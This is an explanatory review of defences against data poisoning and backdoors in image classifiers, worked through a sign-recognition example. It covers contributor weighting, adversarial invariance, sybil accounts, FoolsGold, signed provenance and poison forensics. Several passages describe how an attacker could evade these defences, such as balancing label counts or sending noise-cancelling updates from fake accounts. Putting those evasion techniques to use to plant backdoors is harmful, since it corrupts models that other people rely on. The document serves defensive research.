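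An honest contributor's gradient is also a better guide when it averages over more examples. Hoang conjectures, from an informal argument, that an attacker would gain full control only if D were at least about N·H²/P², where H and P now count contributors and N is the number of examples from each honest one. Like the theorem about photographers with ten pictures each, this suggests that a company should ask for more data from each contributor. Hoang adds that the attacker's task is easier when honest contributors label things differently.

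For four honest contributors with 2,250 images each and one attacker, the estimate is 36,000 parameters, ignoring the unknown constant. Modern image networks have millions of parameters, but the estimate is for linear models, and Hoang says that results for neural networks would be very hard to prove.

Source-based learning also might not stop a backdoor that falls short of full control. The geometric median is a weighted average that gives every contributor some weight, unless it coincides with one of the gradients. In each step, the honest gradients would push the model towards reading signs correctly and would barely affect its response to yellow squares. E's gradient would also push it towards responding to the trigger, and part of that push would remain in the median. Hoang didn't test whether thousands of such steps would be enough to teach the backdoor.

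### Weights that change during training

*Training Neural Networks on Data Sources with Unknown Reliability* (Capstick, Palermo and colleagues, 2022) presents a weighting method for deep networks that needs no trusted data. It uses an example to show why tagging data by source helps. If one of ten equal sources supplies noise half of the time and the other nine are clean, an untagged example has a 5% chance of being noise, while one tagged as coming from the bad source has a 50% chance.

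Their method, Loss Adapted Plasticity, relies on the fact that networks usually learn clean examples before they memorise noisy ones. Early in training, a noisy source should therefore have a higher loss than the rest. The program keeps a count C for each source, starting at zero. At each update, it compares the source's average loss over the last 25 batches with the average for the other sources. If the source's loss is higher by more than 0.8 standard deviations, C goes up by one. Otherwise C goes down by one, though never below zero. The program then multiplies the source's effect on the model by

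1 − tanh²(0.005 · C).

This factor falls from 0.79 when C is 100 to 0.42 at 200 and 0.07 at 400. Every source contributes at first, and the unreliable ones gradually lose influence before the network memorises their mistakes.

In one test, Capstick and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among ten sources and corrupted everything from four of them. When those four had random labels, a small network reached 57.5% accuracy with ordinary training and 62.7% with the new method. When every image in a corrupted batch had the same randomly chosen label, the new method raised accuracy from 51.8% to 63.2%. On clean data, both methods reached about 68%. The new method also raised accuracy from 76.0% to 80.3% with random labels in a larger network that already used another defence against noise.

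These tests used noisy images and wrong labels, not triggers, and there is good reason to expect a different result with a backdoor. A network can easily learn a yellow square that always goes with "80 km/h", whereas random labels are hard to learn. If E patches all of its images, the network may fit them sooner than anyone else's. E's loss would then fall below the average, and E would keep its full influence to the end of training. If E poisons only 15 images, they can hardly change its average loss.

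This method, too, could penalise an honest contributor with unusual pictures. If D photographs signs at night, the loss on its pictures may stay high because they are hard to read, and the method would reduce D's influence. Capstick and colleagues assume that all clean data comes from the same distribution, and they warn that what looks like noise may be data about a minority group. A company that weighted contributors by their loss could give D's night photographs less weight than E's pictures with yellow squares.

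## Training one model that cannot tell contributors apart

Weighting works only if the company can pick out the harmful contributor. The company can instead train one classifier on everyone's data, without judging contributors, and penalise it when its answers reveal who supplied an image. A rule learned only from E's pictures should reveal that E supplied an image, so the penalty should discourage the classifier from learning that rule.

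Hayes and Ohrimenko proposed this defence in *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (2018) for hospitals, banks and other organisations that pool their records. They tested it on tables and text, not images, and against an attack closely related to the backdoor attack.

### Links planted in ordinary attributes

Suppose several banks train a joint model to judge mortgage applications. One bank alters some of its own records, setting an attribute such as race or gender to a chosen value and changing the label to "rejected". The joint model learns to associate that value with rejection, so the other banks turn away applicants who have it, and some of those applicants may become customers of the malicious bank.

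Hayes and Ohrimenko call this a contamination attack. Unlike a backdoor attacker, this attacker doesn't need to do anything after training, because people with the attribute apply to the other banks anyway.

The attacker has to keep the joint model useful. A trusted server holds all the data and gives a party the joint model only if that model makes fewer errors on the party's validation data than one trained on the party's own records.

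Contamination accuracy is the share of records with the chosen attribute that the model assigns to the attacker's label. It includes records for which that label is correct, so it can be above zero even without an attack. The experiments divided three datasets among ten parties: 20,000 records each from Adult (personal details) and Credit Card (payment histories), and 10,747 newsgroup postings from News20. The table gives average contamination accuracy over 50 random divisions.

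| Data and task | Planted link | No contamination | 5% of records contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: predict education level | race "Black" → low education | 0% | 22% |
| Credit Card: predict missed payments | single men → default | 11% | 23% |
| News20: predict topic | "Computer" → baseball | 0% | 37% |
| News20: predict topic | "BMW" → baseball | 0% | 38% |

The joint model still did better on validation data than a single party's model, so the server would have released it.

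If one of ten equal parties is an attacker, poisoning 5% of the pool means poisoning half of that party's contribution. A patch attack on images needs far less poison and has a stronger effect. The difference probably arises because the honest parties' records also include single men and postings about BMWs, mostly with other labels, which contradict the planted link.

Simpler checks did not reliably expose the attacker. Hayes and Ohrimenko used a chi-square test to compare the distribution of an attribute between pairs of parties. When the attacker altered 1% of its records, the results looked like those for two honest parties. Above 5%, the results differed clearly, but those for honest parties with different customers might differ too. Training without one party's data and then testing on it also failed when the contaminated records made up about 1% to 8% of the training set.

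### Two networks with opposite aims

The defence adds a second network, g, during training. It receives only the output of the classifier f, meaning the scores for each class, and guesses which party supplied the record. Let

- L_f be the average log-probability that f gives to the supplied label
- L_g be the average log-probability that g gives to the correct party.

The two networks train together on

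min over f, max over g of c · L_g − L_f.

Training adjusts g to identify contributors as well as possible, and adjusts f to predict labels well while making g fail. The constant c sets how much making g fail counts, and Hayes and Ohrimenko used c = 3. If g can only guess among five equal contributors, L_g is log(1/5), or about −1.61. It rises towards zero as g gets better at identifying them. After training, the company discards g and uses f alone, without tags.

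Hayes and Ohrimenko call this adversarial training. The term usually means training on deliberately distorted images, which needs no tags. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* that one form of the usual kind gives notable protection against patch triggers.

If E patches all 1,000 of its images and labels them "80 km/h", a backdoored classifier predicts "80 km/h" for every image from E and for only 4% of the others. The second network can then identify E's images fairly well, which raises L_g. A classifier that ignores the square predicts the same mixture of labels for every contributor and avoids the penalty.

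The formal guarantee has two parts. The first, which Hayes and Ohrimenko take from earlier work by Louppe and colleagues, assumes that training finds a classifier that predicts labels as well as the data allows while g can do no better than guess. The classifier's outputs F are then statistically independent of the party Q. The second part introduces a variable Z for the contaminated data and assumes that

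H(Z | Q) = 0,

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The condition means that knowing the party settles the value of Z completely. Anything independent of Q is also independent of whatever Q determines, so F is independent of Z.

Hayes and Ohrimenko acknowledge that such a classifier may not exist if the parties' data really differ, and that training may not find one even if one exists.

### Results with the defence

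In the main comparison, one party contaminated 10% of the pool for Adult and Credit Card, which was all of that party's data, and 5% for News20. The defence substantially lowered contamination accuracy on all three datasets, and the defended model had higher validation accuracy than either the undefended joint model or a single party's model. On Adult, contamination accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained by one honest party, no matter how many records the attacker contaminated.

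On Adult, Hayes and Ohrimenko then let the attacker control between one and nine of the ten parties. They changed the penalty slightly, training the classifier to make g's guesses as even as possible across the parties. The defence still reduced contamination accuracy when the attacker controlled seven parties, whereas a majority vote and the theorem of Konstantinov and colleagues both require an honest majority.

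However, it is only one experiment against one attack. Total contamination also stayed at 5% or 10% of the pool, so seven attackers together had no more poisoned records than one. At 5%, each of the seven contaminated only about 143 of its 2,000 records. Seven parties that each contaminated half of their data would be a much harder test.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the work in 2018, objected that none of the attackers adapted to the defence. The reviewer also noted that successful training in the experiments depended on the choice of c.

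### How the penalty treats a yellow square

The similarity between backdoor and contamination attacks is a reason to expect the defence to carry over to images. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats a backdoor trigger as a feature that an attacker adds to create a false correlation with the target label, and a contamination attack does much the same with an existing feature. But in all of Hayes and Ohrimenko's experiments, honest parties also had records with the contaminated attribute, even in an extra test where an invented word was inserted into 5% of every party's postings. With a yellow square that only E uses, no honest example contradicts the false rule, so learning it improves the classifier's fit to the training data much more.

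The table compares that gain, the drop in ordinary loss, with the penalty the backdoor incurs. It considers two classifiers trained on the sign company's 10,000 images, one that ignores the square and one that has the backdoor and fits every label. The figures are calculated from the objective, not experimental, and assume that both classifiers fit the data as well as they can and that g is as good as possible.

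| What E does | Gain from the backdoor | Penalty at c = 3 | c needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons all 1,000 images | 0.31 | 0.74 | 1.3 |
| Poisons 15 images | 0.011 | 0.0007 | 48 |
| Poisons 15 images and keeps its label counts even | 0.011 | 0 | none |

The penalty is large enough to stop the conspicuous attack, but about 16 times too small to stop the attack with 15 images. The second network has access only to the classifier's predictions, not to the yellow squares. The classifier predicts "80 km/h" for 5.5% of E's images and 4% of everyone else's, and this difference hardly helps the second network identify E.

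In the third row, E submits 25 genuine 80 km/h signs along with the 15 false ones, so that each of the 25 labels still appears 40 times. A backdoored classifier then gives the same mixture of answers for E as for everyone else, while a classifier that reads the signs correctly gives "80 km/h" less often for E and incurs a small penalty. An attacker who knows about the defence can therefore make it slightly favour the backdoor just by counting labels.

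The theorem doesn't rule this out, because its second condition fails. The contributor tag determines whether an image is poisoned if E poisons everything, but not if E poisons only 15 images out of 1,000. The condition also failed in Hayes and Ohrimenko's tests with half of the attacker's records contaminated. The defence still helped in those tests, but the honest data already counteracted the false link.

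A trigger spread evenly over many contributors, or over many accounts belonging to one person, also identifies nobody and goes unpenalised.

### Honest contributors who can be told apart

Neural networks can often tell image collections apart easily, even when nobody has tampered with the images. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), networks learned to name the collection an image came from, and four of the five designs tested were right more than 80% of the time. Saleknia and Sabokrou note in *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) that the main network scored 84.7% on three web collections, while 20 human experts scored 45.4% and guessing would give 33%.

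Saleknia and Sabokrou attribute much of the networks' success to the images' original resolution, which leaves traces even after the images are resized to the same size. When they grouped the images by content instead, the groups matched the collections little better than chance.

Differences of this kind shouldn't affect the defence much. The second network receives only the classifier's answers, so a contributor's camera matters only if it affects those answers. The scratch on D's lens is harmless as long as D photographs every kind of sign. But if D photographs only 80 km/h signs, the penalty discourages correct answers about D's pictures as well as reliance on the scratch.

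Hayes and Ohrimenko tested the defence on contributors with dissimilar data by dividing the Adult dataset into nine parties by occupation. The defence lowered validation accuracy only from 71.5% to 70.9%. A separate network trained to identify the party from the classifier's output was right 64.2% of the time without the defence and 19.3% with it, compared with 11.1% for random guessing. The defence therefore also improves privacy, since it makes it harder to work out, for example, which hospital a patient's record came from.

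Sign photographs could be a harder case. Suppose only D has photographed the mountain-road sign, and it makes up 4% of D's pictures. Every correct answer of "mountain road" then identifies D. The same calculation as before gives a penalty of about 0.04 at c = 3, nearly 60 times the penalty on E's 15 poisoned images. Raising c to counter E's poisoning would make the classifier stop recognising the rare sign long before it stopped responding to the yellow square.

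In the extreme case, each of five equal contributors photographs five kinds of sign that nobody else photographs. With any c above 1, training then favours a classifier that narrows each sign down to five candidates, one from each contributor, and gives each candidate a probability of 20%.

### Other kinds of invariance

Later researchers have used several forms of invariance, which means training a model to rely on what stays the same between groups of data. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) distinguishes two forms. Marginal invariance requires a model's internal features, or its answers, to have the same distribution in every group. Hayes and Ohrimenko's penalty is an example. Conditional invariance requires a given feature to predict the label in the same way in every group.

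Conditional invariance suits contamination attacks better, because an attribute that predicts "rejected" at only one bank violates it directly. It could also help against a common trigger such as graffiti. It offers little against a yellow square that appears in only one contributor's photos, because there is no second group in which to check what it predicts.

Applying marginal invariance to a network's internal features doesn't solve the problem either, because a backdoored network can represent a patched stop sign in the same way as a genuine 80 km/h sign. That leaves no new difference for the second network to detect. *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2021) shows how an attacker can exploit such matching in domain-adversarial networks. These networks train on labelled images from one collection and unlabelled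 images from another, while making the two collections look alike to a second network. The attacker added mislabelled images from the second collection, equal to 10% of its size. On four digit-recognition tasks, accuracy on the second collection fell from 76–93% to 0.5–6%, because the network matched each digit in one collection with the wrong digit in the other.

This attack targeted general accuracy rather than planting a backdoor, and the second collection had no honest labels to contradict the false ones, whereas each of the sign company's contributors supplies labels. Still, the result shows that making groups look alike doesn't ensure that the right classes end up together.

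No published study seems to test Hayes and Ohrimenko's defence against an image backdoor. *ArcGen* (2025) draws on domain-adversarial training to detect backdoored models, but its goal is consistency across network designs, not contributors.

The closest successful use of contributor identity comes from federated learning. Wang, Koyejo and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks*, compare the changes that contributors' data would make to the model, instead of comparing the model's answers. Let gᵢₖ be the change that contributor i proposes for parameter k. The server changes that parameter only if

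|Σᵢ sign(gᵢₖ)| / N > τ,

where N is the number of contributors and τ is a threshold. With five contributors and τ = 0.5, at least four have to push the parameter in the same direction. The server then discards the largest and smallest proposals and averages the rest, so that one huge proposal can't dominate.

The CIFAR-10 test had 100 contributors, with 20 taking part in each round, and the attacker controlled a fifth of them. The attacker used unusual images that honest contributors were unlikely to have. With ordinary averaging, the attack success rate was 71.7% and clean accuracy was 67.9%. The new rule cut attack success to 0.1%, with clean accuracy at 67.7%. Discarding extreme proposals without requiring agreement left attack success at 51.2%. The rule was less effective when the model classified the sentiment of Twitter posts, where attack success fell only from 44.0% to 29.6%.

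E can't defeat this rule by keeping its label counts even, because the server compares how each contributor's data would change the model. The sign company holds all the images, so it could calculate a separate change for each contributor and apply the same rule, although Wang and colleagues didn't test that arrangement. The rule would still need most contributors to be honest. It would probably also have trouble with the mountain-road sign, because only D's pictures would train the model to recognise it.

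## Fake accounts, provenance records and tracing a backdoor to its contributor

Every contributor-aware defence depends on its tags. Voting gives each tag one vote, and a certificate counts how many tags an attacker would need to control. If one person can hold many tags or move images between tags, these defences are much weaker than they look. After an attack, the tags are also the company's only link between a poisoned image and whoever supplied it.

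### One person with many accounts

In the sign company's vote, E has one model in five and loses 4 to 1. Suppose E opens five more accounts and spreads its images over all six. The company now lists ten contributors and trains ten models, six of them E's. A stop sign with a yellow square gets six votes for "80 km/h" and four for "stop". Four extra accounts would have been enough for E to win 5 to 4.

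When ten models agree on an answer, the certificate guarantees it against up to four malicious tags, but E holds six, and nothing in the certificate shows this. E doesn't need new photographs for the extra accounts. Splitting 1,000 images among six accounts would leave about 167 for each model, which may be too few to train a good one, but E could submit slightly altered copies of all 1,000 from every account.

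Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, analysed this problem for peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files and do calculations for each other. Such a network might keep a file on several computers in case one is hostile, but this does not help if one owner controls them all. Douceur distinguishes an entity (a real participant) from an identity (the name under which it appears). In a sybil attack, one entity presents several identities.

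He argues that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, no practical system can prevent this. Two strangers can prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. A system might require every newcomer to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing time, or to store a lot of data. If an attacker has ρ times the resources of the weakest participant that the system is meant to admit, the attacker can pass as ρ participants (rounded down). Unless everyone takes the test at the same time, an attacker can pass it repeatedly with the same computer and get as many identities as it likes.

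Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't help much. If the system admits anyone with q vouchers, q malicious members can admit an unlimited number of fake members. If honest members run their tests at different times, even a single weak attacker can gain several identities by passing the tests of one group of q members at a time, using a new name for each group. With 100 honest members and q = 10, the attacker gets ten identities.

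The sign company could require photographs instead of the puzzle. If each account had to supply 150 different pictures, E's 1,000 would be enough for six accounts. A minimum of 600 would limit E to one account, but it would also exclude most volunteers, and E could qualify for more accounts by spending another few days taking pictures.

The practical defence against fake accounts is an authority that checks who people are. Douceur points out that many systems rely on one implicitly. For example, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on the organisation that allocates the addresses, and an unrelated change in how addresses work can remove the protection. A company that buys images from five firms under contract has good evidence that they are separate firms. An app that asks only for an email address has almost no evidence that its accounts belong to different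 people. In web collections tagged by domain, an attacker can appear as a new contributor by buying another domain.

Identity checks don't stop real people who act together. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, cite a group of extremists who submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels under an antisemitic label to mislead Google's image search. Even a perfect register of users would have listed them as separate people, and their false labels would still have agreed.

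Methods that compare contributors with trusted images are less vulnerable to fake accounts, because supplying data under several names does not make it more credible. Methods that need an honest majority of contributors lack this protection.

### Accounts that push the model the same way

Fake accounts may be detectable if they all try to teach the model the same false rule. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduces FoolsGold, a defence based on this idea for federated learning, where the server can compare only the clients' updates.

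They first showed that an attacker may need only a few accounts. In their experiment, ten honest clients each held the images of one handwritten digit, and each malicious client held images of 1s labelled as 7s.

| | No attacker | One malicious account | Two malicious accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other nine digits | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |
| Accuracy on 1s | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
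| 1s classified as 7s | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |

Two accounts were enough because only one honest client had any 1s, so the attacker's accounts outnumbered it two to one. At the sign company, an attacker who wanted to mislabel ordinary stop signs would have to outweigh A, B, C and D together, but a backdoor attacker who used a yellow square would not have to outweigh any of them.

FoolsGold gives each client a weight as follows:

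1. Add up all the updates that client i has sent so far and call the sum Hᵢ.
2. For each pair of clients, compute the cosine similarity cᵢⱼ = (Hᵢ · Hⱼ) / (‖Hᵢ‖ ‖Hⱼ‖). This is 1 if the two sums point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. Let vᵢ be client i's highest similarity to anyone. If vⱼ is larger than vᵢ, multiply cᵢⱼ by vᵢ/vⱼ.
4. Set the weight αᵢ to 1 minus client i's highest remaining similarity, then divide all the weights by the largest one.
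5. Replace each αᵢ with κ(ln(αᵢ/(1 − αᵢ)) + 0.5), cut off at 0 and 1, and multiply the client's updates by the result.

The method compares the directions of updates instead of their lengths because an attacker can easily change an update's length, but turning it away from the false rule weakens the attack. Step 3 is meant to spare honest clients whose updates happen to resemble an attacker's. Suppose two fake accounts have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and an honest client's closest match is one of them, at 0.5. Step 3 reduces the honest client's similarity to 0.26. Step 5 widens the differences between weights. With κ = 1, the setting in the main experiments, weights below 0.38 become 0 and weights above 0.62 become 1. Without this step, an attacker could make up for small weights by adding more accounts.

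In the most extreme test, 990 fake accounts joined ten honest clients, and FoolsGold still blocked the attack while keeping accuracy high. Multi-Krum, the main competing defence, discards the updates that lie farthest from the others. It failed once more than a third of the clients were fake, even though Fung and colleagues gave it the exact number of attackers, which FoolsGold does not need.

They also varied how much the clients' data overlapped, using handwritten digits and photographs of faces. Attack success stayed below 1% in every combination. In the most mixed version, the fake accounts had examples of every class and mislabelled only one class, so about a tenth of their data was false. This result is more encouraging than one from a test in which all the attackers' data is poisoned. But a tenth is still a larger share than E's 15 images in 1,000, and most of those experiments changed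 labels without adding a trigger.

FoolsGold did worst against a single malicious client, because no other client's updates resembled its own. The sign company's original problem is this case, since E holds one account. FoolsGold would give full weight to E, and also to D for its pictures of the rare mountain-road sign, because nobody else's updates look like theirs. Voting, by contrast, overrules both. Fung and colleagues suggest adding Multi-Krum, set to expect one attacker, and the combination stopped a lone attacker and a group of five fake accounts at the same time. However, Multi-Krum discards unusual updates, so D would probably lose its protection.

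An attacker who knows about FoolsGold can also make their accounts look different from each other. One account sends a₁ + ζ and another sends a₂ − ζ, where a₁ and a₂ are poisoned updates and ζ is random noise. The two updates look dissimilar, but the noise cancels when the server adds them. This attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared all the model's parameters, but failed when it compared only the most influential tenth, because noise there would interfere with the attack.

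In a more patient version of the attack, each fake account sends poison only while its similarity to the others is below a chosen limit, and sends noise otherwise. FoolsGold caught the attackers when the limit was above 0.27. With a limit of 0.01 they could escape, but they needed at least ten fake accounts for every honest client whose data counteracted the poison. Fung and colleagues accept that an attacker with enough accounts can succeed. FoolsGold therefore raises the number of accounts an attacker needs, which is a real obstacle only if accounts are hard to get.

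The comparison also gets slower as contributors join. Fifty clients form 1,225 pairs, which took less than 1.5 seconds to compare, but 1,000 clients form 499,500 pairs. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) criticises FoolsGold for this slowdown and for its memory use, and proposes a related method, SybilWall, for networks without a central server.

### Honest contributors who resemble each other

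FoolsGold relies on honest contributors sending different updates. If several of them photograph the same city, their updates may be so similar that FoolsGold wrongly classifies them as fake accounts run by one person.

In *CONTRA*, Awan, Luo and Li (2021) tested this under more realistic conditions, with 100 clients but only ten taking part in each round. They varied the clients' data from almost one class each to nearly identical mixtures of classes. Across their label-flipping tests on three datasets, FoolsGold's accuracy averaged 76.3%, about ten percentage points below that of unattacked models.

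Like FoolsGold, CONTRA looks for similar updates. It differs mainly in averaging a client's k highest similarities, instead of only the highest, and in keeping a reputation score for each client. Clients with low scores are less likely to take part in later rounds. With CONTRA, accuracy averaged 80.8% and attack success 0.9%, compared with an attack success of 3.2% for FoolsGold.

In the backdoor tests, a third of the clients were malicious and the honest clients' data was fairly similar.

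| Images | FoolsGold, clean accuracy | CONTRA, clean accuracy | FoolsGold, attack success | CONTRA, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 81.4% | 87.4% | 18% | 2.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 82% | 3.85% | 0.9% |

Awan and colleagues attribute FoolsGold's loss of accuracy to its wrongly penalising honest clients that have similar data. On handwritten digits, however, both FoolsGold and CONTRA were least accurate when the clients' data differed most, probably because such data is harder to learn from in any case. Averaged over five proportions of attackers, CONTRA was more accurate than FoolsGold by 3.8 points when the data differed most and by 5.4 points when it was nearly identical. The similarity of honest clients therefore seems to hurt FoolsGold, but it explains only some of the loss.

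Unlike FoolsGold, CONTRA requires its operator to choose k from an estimate of the number of attackers. It is also weaker against a lone attacker. In one test, the attack success rate rose from 1.9% with 20 malicious clients to 8.43% with one, and adding Multi-Krum reduced it to 2.7%.

Before any of this, a company that holds the images can run a simpler check by searching for near-duplicates across accounts. This would expose E's six altered copies of one collection, but not six separate sets of photographs.

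### What image collections record

Dawson and colleagues call contributor tags common and standard in image databases. This is true of some large collections. Open Images and YFCC100M both draw on the photo-sharing site Flickr. Open Images lists the author of each picture, and YFCC100M records the account that uploaded each one. A company could use either field as a contributor tag.

Neither field was meant for security. Both identify the photographer or uploader, not the labeller, and one person may have several accounts on a photo site. Contributions are also likely to be very unequal when anyone can upload, so one contributor's tag may cover three photographs and another's 30,000.

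The datasets in most of these experiments have no record of who contributed each image. CIFAR-10 comes with images, labels and file names but no contributors, so researchers have to invent contributors and divide the images among them. Such records can therefore fairly be called common in collections taken from photo-sharing sites, but not standard.

Records can also get lost or altered when people copy a dataset. Stokes, England and Kane (2021) observe in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* that copies of training data are widespread and that publishers rarely protect them with more than a checksum on a website. Anyone who can change the images in such a copy can presumably also change any contributor numbers stored with them.

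### Signed records

Stokes and colleagues propose to protect datasets with digital signatures. Their system, VAMP, adapts an earlier one for proving where news photographs and videos come from. It works in four steps:

1. The dataset's publisher writes a manifest, a file that describes the dataset, says where the master copy is and lists the sources it came from.
2. The publisher computes a cryptographic hash of the images and labels and puts it in the manifest. A large dataset can have a separate hash for each chunk.
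3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities, confirms who owns the matching public key.
4. Before training, the developer uses the public key to check the signature, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with those in the manifest.

A mismatch means someone has changed the data since the publisher signed it. VAMP treats the training software and the finished model in the same way. It can also record each manifest in a shared ledger that preserves the order of publication, which exposes a signer who backdates a file by setting a false clock.

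A manifest can link to the manifests of its source data. The sign company could ask each contributor to sign its own images and labels, then publish a manifest for the pool that links to all five contributors' manifests. An employee who moved E's pictures into D's contribution would invalidate both signatures.

But E can sign 1,000 pictures with yellow squares and false labels, and they will pass every check, because a valid signature shows only that the data has not changed since E signed it. Stokes and colleagues claim to protect against only one class of poisoning attack, and they assume that their servers, the ledger and the certificate authorities are secure. They describe a working system but do not test it on poisoned data.

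Signatures don't prevent sybil attacks either, unless the authority issues only one certificate to each person. But they make the record more useful after an attack, because E can't easily claim that someone else added the squares later. E could still say that a thief had used its key, and this might be true.

In May 2025, US and allied security agencies recommended that organisations track where their data comes from and use digital signatures. Cinà and colleagues recommend combining special defences with older security practices: let only trusted users change training data, vary the times and places of collection, and keep a log of who handled what. They expect the log to identify malicious users after an attack, so that the company can exclude them or reduce their access. However, a log doesn't show which of 10,000 submissions caused a particular mistake.

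### From a misread sign to similar training images

If a car fails to respond to stop signs with yellow squares on them, and the company obtains a picture of one, it can search for the training images that the network treats most like that picture. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) takes this approach.

CalTrain is a system for organisations that won't show each other their data. Each participant encrypts its images and sends them to a server with a secure enclave, a part of the processor whose contents even the server's owner can't read. Participants send the enclave their keys only after checking which program it is running. The enclave decrypts the images and rejects any that don't come from a registered participant. It has only 128 megabytes of protected memory, so the first layers of the network run inside it and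 the rest outside.

This keeps out strangers but not E, who is registered. As Fung and colleagues note, a secure enclave will faithfully train on malicious data.

CalTrain therefore prepares for an investigation by passing every training image through the trained network and storing a fingerprint, a summary of how the network represents the image, with a record of who contributed it. When someone reports a wrong answer, CalTrain finds the training images whose fingerprints are most similar to that of the misclassified image, along with their contributors. For the stop sign with a yellow square, the matches should mostly be E's patched images, since a backdoored network responds to the square in all of them.

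Investigators can't turn a fingerprint back into a picture, so they have to ask the contributor for the original. Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues assume that participants agree to this beforehand. A guilty participant could refuse, which would be suspicious, or hand over a harmless picture instead. Passing that picture through the network should reveal the substitution, because its fingerprint would differ from the original's.

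Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues report that, in a test with poisoned data from an earlier attack called Trojaning, CalTrain accurately found the poisoned and mislabelled images and the participants who had supplied them. Its models were as accurate as those trained without an enclave. The sign company can already read its contributors' images, so it would need only CalTrain's fingerprints and tags.

Similarity is indirect evidence, however. A network can represent two images similarly even if training on only one of them produced the false rule. If A photographed a correctly labelled stop sign with a yellow sticker, the search might return A's picture alongside E's.

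### Removing images to see what caused the mistake

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, look for the training images that caused a misclassification instead of relying on resemblance. They ask which images the network would have to forget to stop making the mistake. Testing images one at a time doesn't work because removing a single image has little effect. A standard method for estimating each image's influence found the poison with less than 69% precision and recall on CIFAR-10, and had not finished after 15 days on a larger dataset.

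Their method works with groups. It starts with the misread picture x, the wrong answer y, the network F and all the training data:

1. For each training image, compute how the network's last layer would change if the network were trained to have no opinion about that image, giving every class the same probability.
2. Sort the images into two groups according to these changes.
3. Take one group and make the network forget it. This means training F a little further to have no opinion about the images in the group, while keeping its answers on all the others. Call the result F⁻.
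4. Compare the two networks on the misread picture. The group is innocent if L(F(x), y) ≥ L(F⁻(x), y).
5. Set the innocent group aside and divide what remains in the same way, until no more groups can be removed.

L is the usual loss, which is low when the network gives the answer y a high probability. The test in step 4 therefore clears a group if forgetting its pictures doesn't lower the probability of the wrong answer. For a stop sign with a yellow square, forgetting A's honest pictures would leave "80 km/h" as likely as before, while forgetting E's patched pictures would make it much less likely.

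The table gives results for four backdoor attacks, each averaged over 1,000 misclassified images. Precision is the share of flagged images that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned images that the method flagged.

| Attack | Dataset | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| Yellow square | ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
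| Optimised patch | Faces (VGGFace) | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Real eyeglasses | Faces (762 photographs) | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |

The search never took more than four rounds in these tests. The poisoned images it missed in the eyeglasses attack were mostly harmless. Leaving them out of the training data lowered attack success by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number of randomly chosen poisoned images.

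Precision and recall were also at least 98.4% and 96.8% for attacks that keep true labels. The attacks on images, though, had no trigger and aimed to get one chosen picture misclassified. The tests that combined true labels with a trigger used malicious software instead of photographs. The results therefore don't cover the faint patterns on correctly labelled images that can get through shared unlabelled data.

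Shan and colleagues also tested four countermeasures attackers might use to avoid being traced. The most effective reduced precision and recall by less than 4%. Four existing defences, including spectral signatures and Neural Cleanse, did worse than their method when converted into tracing tools. Some worked against simple attacks, but all failed against stronger ones.

All four backdoor attacks in the table poisoned a tenth of the training data. On CIFAR-10 that is 5,000 images, so the method found about 4,945 of them and wrongly flagged about 25 clean ones. If four honest contributors had supplied the clean images, each would have had about six images flagged and the attacker nearly 5,000, which would make the attacker easy to identify.

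Tags may also help when there is less poison. At the same rate of false alarms, five or six clean images in the sign company's pool would be flagged along with E's 15 poisoned ones. About a quarter of the flagged images would then be clean, which is a poor result for judging single images, but the clean ones would be scattered over several contributors while the poisoned ones would all be E's. Nobody has tested whether false alarms stay this rare with only 15 poisoned images.

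A company with tags showing who sent each image could skip the sorting and make the network forget one contributor at a time. Baracaldo and colleagues' filter is similar, but it measures accuracy on clean images, which a backdoor barely affects. Measuring confidence in the known wrong answer would fix this, but the approach would still have trouble with collusion. Shan and colleagues' method sorts images without regard to who sent them, so it can group the poisoned images from all six of E's accounts before anyone looks up the tags.

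*UTrace* (2024) later extended poison forensics to collaborative learning on private data. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) present FLForensics, a method for tracing malicious clients instead of poisoned images. They argue that tracing is needed because defences during training often have limited effect when clients' data differ greatly or many clients are malicious. *PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb and colleagues, 2026) traces poisoned images by clustering their features.

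### From an account to a person

Tracing can start only after someone notices a wrong answer and suspects poisoning, but networks also misclassify signs for ordinary reasons. Shan and colleagues' method traces one observed mistake at a time, so a second backdoor with a different trigger would need its own investigation.

The result also needs careful interpretation, because it identifies the account that sent the poison, not necessarily the person who made it. Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues expect that attackers will sometimes break into an honest participant's computer and submit poisoned images from there. An honest contributor can also cause a false rule by accident, as D might with its scratched lens. Before accusing anyone, the company should look at the flagged pictures and ask how they were made.

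Shan and colleagues hope that tracing will deter attackers, since an attacker has to escape every investigation. This is plausible for five firms with contracts and reputations to lose, but a volunteer who signed up with an email address would lose only an account and could open another the same day.
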